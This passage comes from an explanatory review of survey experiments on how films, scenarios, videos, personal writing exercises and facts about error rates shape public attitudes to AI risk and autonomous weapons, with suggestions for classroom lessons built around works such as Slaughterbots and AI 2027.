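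*Robot and Frank* portrays its robot favourably, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had more negative results. They also describe an earlier experiment by Rapp and others, in which readers used information from fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less often than information from stories with everyday settings. If the same is true of films, viewers may be more likely to believe the claims in *Slaughterbots*, with its news reports and university campus, than those in *The Terminator*.

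Dystopian fiction can change attitudes its makers may not have meant to change. Across the three experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018), dystopian stories consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not measurably reduce trust in politics or people's sense that they could influence it, although many commentators assume they do.

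A campaigner who tested a dystopian film only by asking viewers whether they supported a treaty would miss a change like this. The film might lead some viewers to support the treaty and others to think that sabotaging a laboratory is justified. Jones and Paris were not studying stories about AI, and agreeing that violence can be justified is far from committing it. Still, their result is a good reason to ask students both how worried they are about a danger and which responses to it they consider acceptable.

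### Does video persuade better than text?

The Existential Risk Observatory found larger changes after videos than after articles, but its videos and articles had different content. In *Let’s Get Reel* (2026), researchers in international relations avoided this problem by presenting a foreign policy scenario in four forms:

- a video generated by AI
- a long text with AI-generated images
- the same sort of long text without images
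- a short vignette of the kind that survey researchers normally use

The researchers expected the video to have the strongest effect on feelings and policy preferences. It did no better than the plain long text and slightly worse than the text with images. All three long versions had a greater effect than the short vignette on every measure except attentiveness.

This result counts against the assumption that moving pictures persuade people better than words. The length or the detail probably helped, but the experiment does not separate the two, since a longer text can also contain more reasons. An AI-generated video is a poor substitute for a film with good actors, an experienced director and a plot, so the result applies most directly to the many scenario videos that combine narration with generated or stock pictures. A teacher who can't show one of these videos could give students a detailed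 written version and probably lose little persuasive effect.

Many experiments on autonomous weapons use vignettes of a few paragraphs. If longer materials have stronger effects, those experiments may underestimate the effect a film or full scenario could have.

### Do stories help people think of more dangers?

A story could help students think of dangers they had not considered, even if it doesn't change their opinion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. Their 45 participants came mostly from technical fields and had some interest or training in AI ethics. Each had to describe at least two good and two bad uses of an AI system, such as an app that infers stress from a person's face.

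Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first started the task after an introductory talk. The second heard the talk and also read two short stories about the system, one in which it helped somebody and one in which it did harm. The third discussed such stories with chatbots that played experts and asked about what could go wrong.

The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, three types made up 79.1 per cent of the answers: damage to health or well-being (32.3 per cent), loss of a service or benefit (24.2) and loss of privacy (22.6). The paper's abstract mentions only privacy and well-being, but the total also includes loss of a service or benefit. The other two groups spread their answers more widely. Only people in the discussion group mentioned cultural harms, political harms or technology-assisted violence.

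Zhao and colleagues summarised the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer falls into one type and rises as the answers become more evenly spread across types. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy, which is easier to picture.

| Group | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally common harms |
|---|---|---|
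| No stories | 2.33 | 5 |
| Stories only | 2.93 | 8 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 | 13 |

The gap between the last two rows is larger than the gap between the first two, so discussion may have had a larger effect than reading. This evidence is useful to teachers because the classroom studies described earlier could not show whether discussion helped. But participants held their discussions with chatbots, which offered prompts about bias and misuse and could have suggested new types of harm directly.

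The stories may also have supplied some of the answers. One participant said the stories had drawn attention to "the lack of cultural context", and someone who repeats a problem from a story has not necessarily learned to find problems. Asking people to think of harms from a system that the stories did not cover would be a stricter test.

People who got stories also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about AI, and their sessions lasted longer. Two people sorting the same answers agreed only moderately on which harm each answer described. The score rises with the variety of harms listed, whether or not they are likely, so a person could raise it by listing one serious danger and several absurd ones.

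Participants who read stories also thought of a wider range of benefits. Each had read one hopeful and one negative story about the same system. A lesson that pairs *Slaughterbots* with a story in which an autonomous system saves lives might similarly help students consider both benefits and risks.

### Stories about one's own life

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that helps people write about a future event as if it had happened to them. The writer answers questions about their circumstances, and the program generates an opening that fits the answers, then suggests a few words whenever the writer pauses. The writer can accept or ignore each suggestion.

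The researchers tested the program in two experiments. The first randomly assigned 1,007 Americans to one of three tasks. Some spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. Others read a story by experts about a girl whose cancer was cured by a treatment developed through research. The rest used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment repeated this design with 894 people, but the topic was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted the writer's own day.

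Writing about the risk made it feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. With an effect of 0.36 SD, the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of readers did, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Many readers therefore still felt closer to the risk than many writers did.

Policy views changed less predictably. For science funding, writers were 0.16 SD more supportive than readers, but not reliably more supportive than people who had written about an irrelevant topic. For satellite security, writers were 0.54 SD more supportive than readers, so the average writer was more supportive than about 71 per cent of readers.

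Writing had an effect of 0.80 SD relative to the irrelevant task and 0.36 SD relative to reading an ordinary story, so reading the story had an effect of about 0.44 SD relative to the irrelevant task. The last column of the table gives this estimate of the effect of reading for each outcome.

| Outcome | Writing minus reading | Writing minus irrelevant task | Reading minus irrelevant task |
|---|---|---|---|
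| Closeness, science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Closeness, satellites | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Policy views, science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Policy views, satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Reading a story made both risks feel much closer but hardly changed what people wanted the government to do. If a film about AI works the same way, students could leave the lesson feeling that the danger concerns them personally but with the same views on regulation as before.

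Ashkinaze and colleagues think opinions on satellite security were easier to change because few people held firm ones. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The first experiment's results fit this explanation. Among people who knew little about science funding, writers were 0.32 SD more supportive than readers, while among the others the difference was close to zero. Students who have never thought about autonomous weapons may therefore be easier to influence than adults who have been reading about AI for years. Kestin and Soares saw a similar pattern at Harvard, where newcomers changed their estimates most.

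The experiments also bear on the theory of narrative transportation, which concerns readers who become absorbed in someone else's story. Writing about one's own life affected absorption only to the extent that it made the risk feel closer, and closeness was more strongly linked to policy views than absorption was. The researchers measured closeness, absorption and policy views at the same time, so they can't show which caused which. Even so, the theory may not be the best guide to how a student responds when she imagines an attack on her own street.

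Participants' complaints suggest two difficulties in writing scenarios. Details such as the 14-month wait helped some people picture the future but led others to reject it. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some people also became so interested in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. A student who writes about hiding from drones may likewise learn little about what a treaty should ban.

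Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the program can also make a false danger feel close, since its effect does not depend on the risk being real. One participant received a suggestion about phoning an aunt who had died. Teachers could avoid such suggestions by having students write without a chatbot, but nobody has tested whether the method would still work. The researchers also asked their questions immediately after the task, so it is unknown how long the feeling of closeness lasts.

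### Facts about the weapon

Young and Carpenter found that reminders of robot films made little difference to most people's views on autonomous weapons. Facts about the weapons have a large effect. In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, gave 999 Americans a vignette about a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can use either a drone with a human pilot or one that chooses its own target. Participants said which drone they preferred.

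The experiment randomly varied what participants were told about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. In the group told nothing about this risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling another group that the risk was equal roughly doubled the odds of choosing the autonomous drone, which implies a share of around 13 per cent. When the piloted drone carried a slightly higher risk, the odds were ten times those in the equal-risk group, which implies that about 60 per cent chose the autonomous one.

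Making the autonomous drone much safer than the piloted one had little further effect. Roughly a third of people still preferred the human pilot, even though this put civilians at greater risk. Some of them may have doubted the figures, but others probably objected to a machine making the decision, however well it performed. Students in the Harvard module on autonomous weapons learn to separate these two objections.

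In the group given no risk figures, most people who preferred the human pilot gave reasons related to mistakes. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted drone about 37 per cent. Many of the objections therefore rest on a belief about performance that could change if the machines improved. This supports Russell's view that campaigners made a strategic mistake by concentrating on accidents.

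Legal accountability affected people's choices less than campaigners might expect. People who read that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths chose the autonomous drone about as often as people who read the same risk figures without this assurance. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anybody legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

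People who read the vignette had to choose between two drones. They could not reject the strike and were not asked about a treaty. Somebody could prefer the safer drone in this village and still want to ban autonomous weapons, perhaps because cheap ones would make attacks more common. The experiment shows that a single statistic can change which weapon people prefer, but not that it would change their position on a ban.

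A later experiment tested the same question in Brazil, Germany, China and the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries. People in China were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the American result probably does not depend on the enemy in the story being insurgents.

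These experiments suggest a useful addition to a lesson on *Slaughterbots*. Teachers could ask students whether they would support the weapon if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers, and then if it made more. Students whose answer changes need evidence about error rates, which the film does not provide, while the others need to explain what else they object to.

### Do nearer dates or vivid scenarios raise concern?

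A survey experiment from March 2024, described by UC Merced, tested whether a scenario alarms people more when it is set closer to the present. Participants read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions. They were randomly assigned a version that put this in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no date. Those who read 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those who read 2060.

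If this also holds for AI existential risk, the year in the title of *AI 2027* may have affected arguments among forecasters more than it affected ordinary readers' fears. But the vignette was about jobs, and a year in a short text is easy to overlook or disbelieve. A month-by-month story reminds readers many more times that the danger is close.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came nearer to testing a work like *AI 2027*, though with experts as readers. Field surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level, and 87 of them continued past the reading. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random:

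- an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right aims
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of rapid AI progress, which Field chose as a vivid scenario set in the near future
- an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a *Wired* news article about AI that did not mention extinction

Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid scenario did not clearly raise concern more than the news article did.

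Field interprets the small changes as evidence that experts hold firm and opposing worldviews. That may be true, but an average of 22 readers per text is too few to show it, and the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the scenario and the news article. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed took part, so people with strong views may also be overrepresented in the sample.

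The experts rated Russell's excerpt as the most convincing of the four, though the ratings differed only slightly. One expert dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extending a trend line into the future. Readers who know a subject may distrust vivid detail, which would limit how useful a scenario is for engineers.

### The message test in which extinction came last

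Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They base this partly on a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Unlike the other studies here, it was not a randomised experiment, because the researchers did not assign people to different messages and compare their attitudes afterwards. The paper nonetheless reports it under the heading "Experimental validation".

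Each participant saw four short messages at a time, drawn at random from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each person saw every message more than three times on average. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest.

This method ranks messages well, but the ranking does not show how much effect any message would have. Suppose that reading about jobs makes 12 people in 100 willing to sign a petition, reading about children makes 11 willing, and reading about extinction makes 9 willing. Extinction would rank last but still persuade three-quarters as many people as jobs. Participants have to choose a best and a worst message, so one theme would come last even if none of the messages persuaded anybody.

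People are also not always good at predicting what will move them. The researchers wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they recorded only choices between sentences, not signatures or letters. The test is therefore better evidence of which messages interest people than of their attitudes or actions.

The abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, the youngest group tested and the closest in age to students. A class might therefore not find the subject as remote as the overall ranking suggests.

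The test is a poor guide to films and scenarios because each message was a single sentence, too short for the characters and events that might absorb a reader. One message about mental health told a miniature story in which a chatbot therapist leaves a user unsure what is real. It did badly enough to pull down the average for its theme, but that is weak evidence about *Writing Doom*.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that *AI 2027* is less effective than it could be because people underestimate exponential growth, so the rapid progress it describes feels unrealistic. They infer this from psychological research on other subjects, and acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that such biases affect how people respond to AI risk. They call for controlled studies that show people different accounts of the danger and measure what they think and do afterwards.
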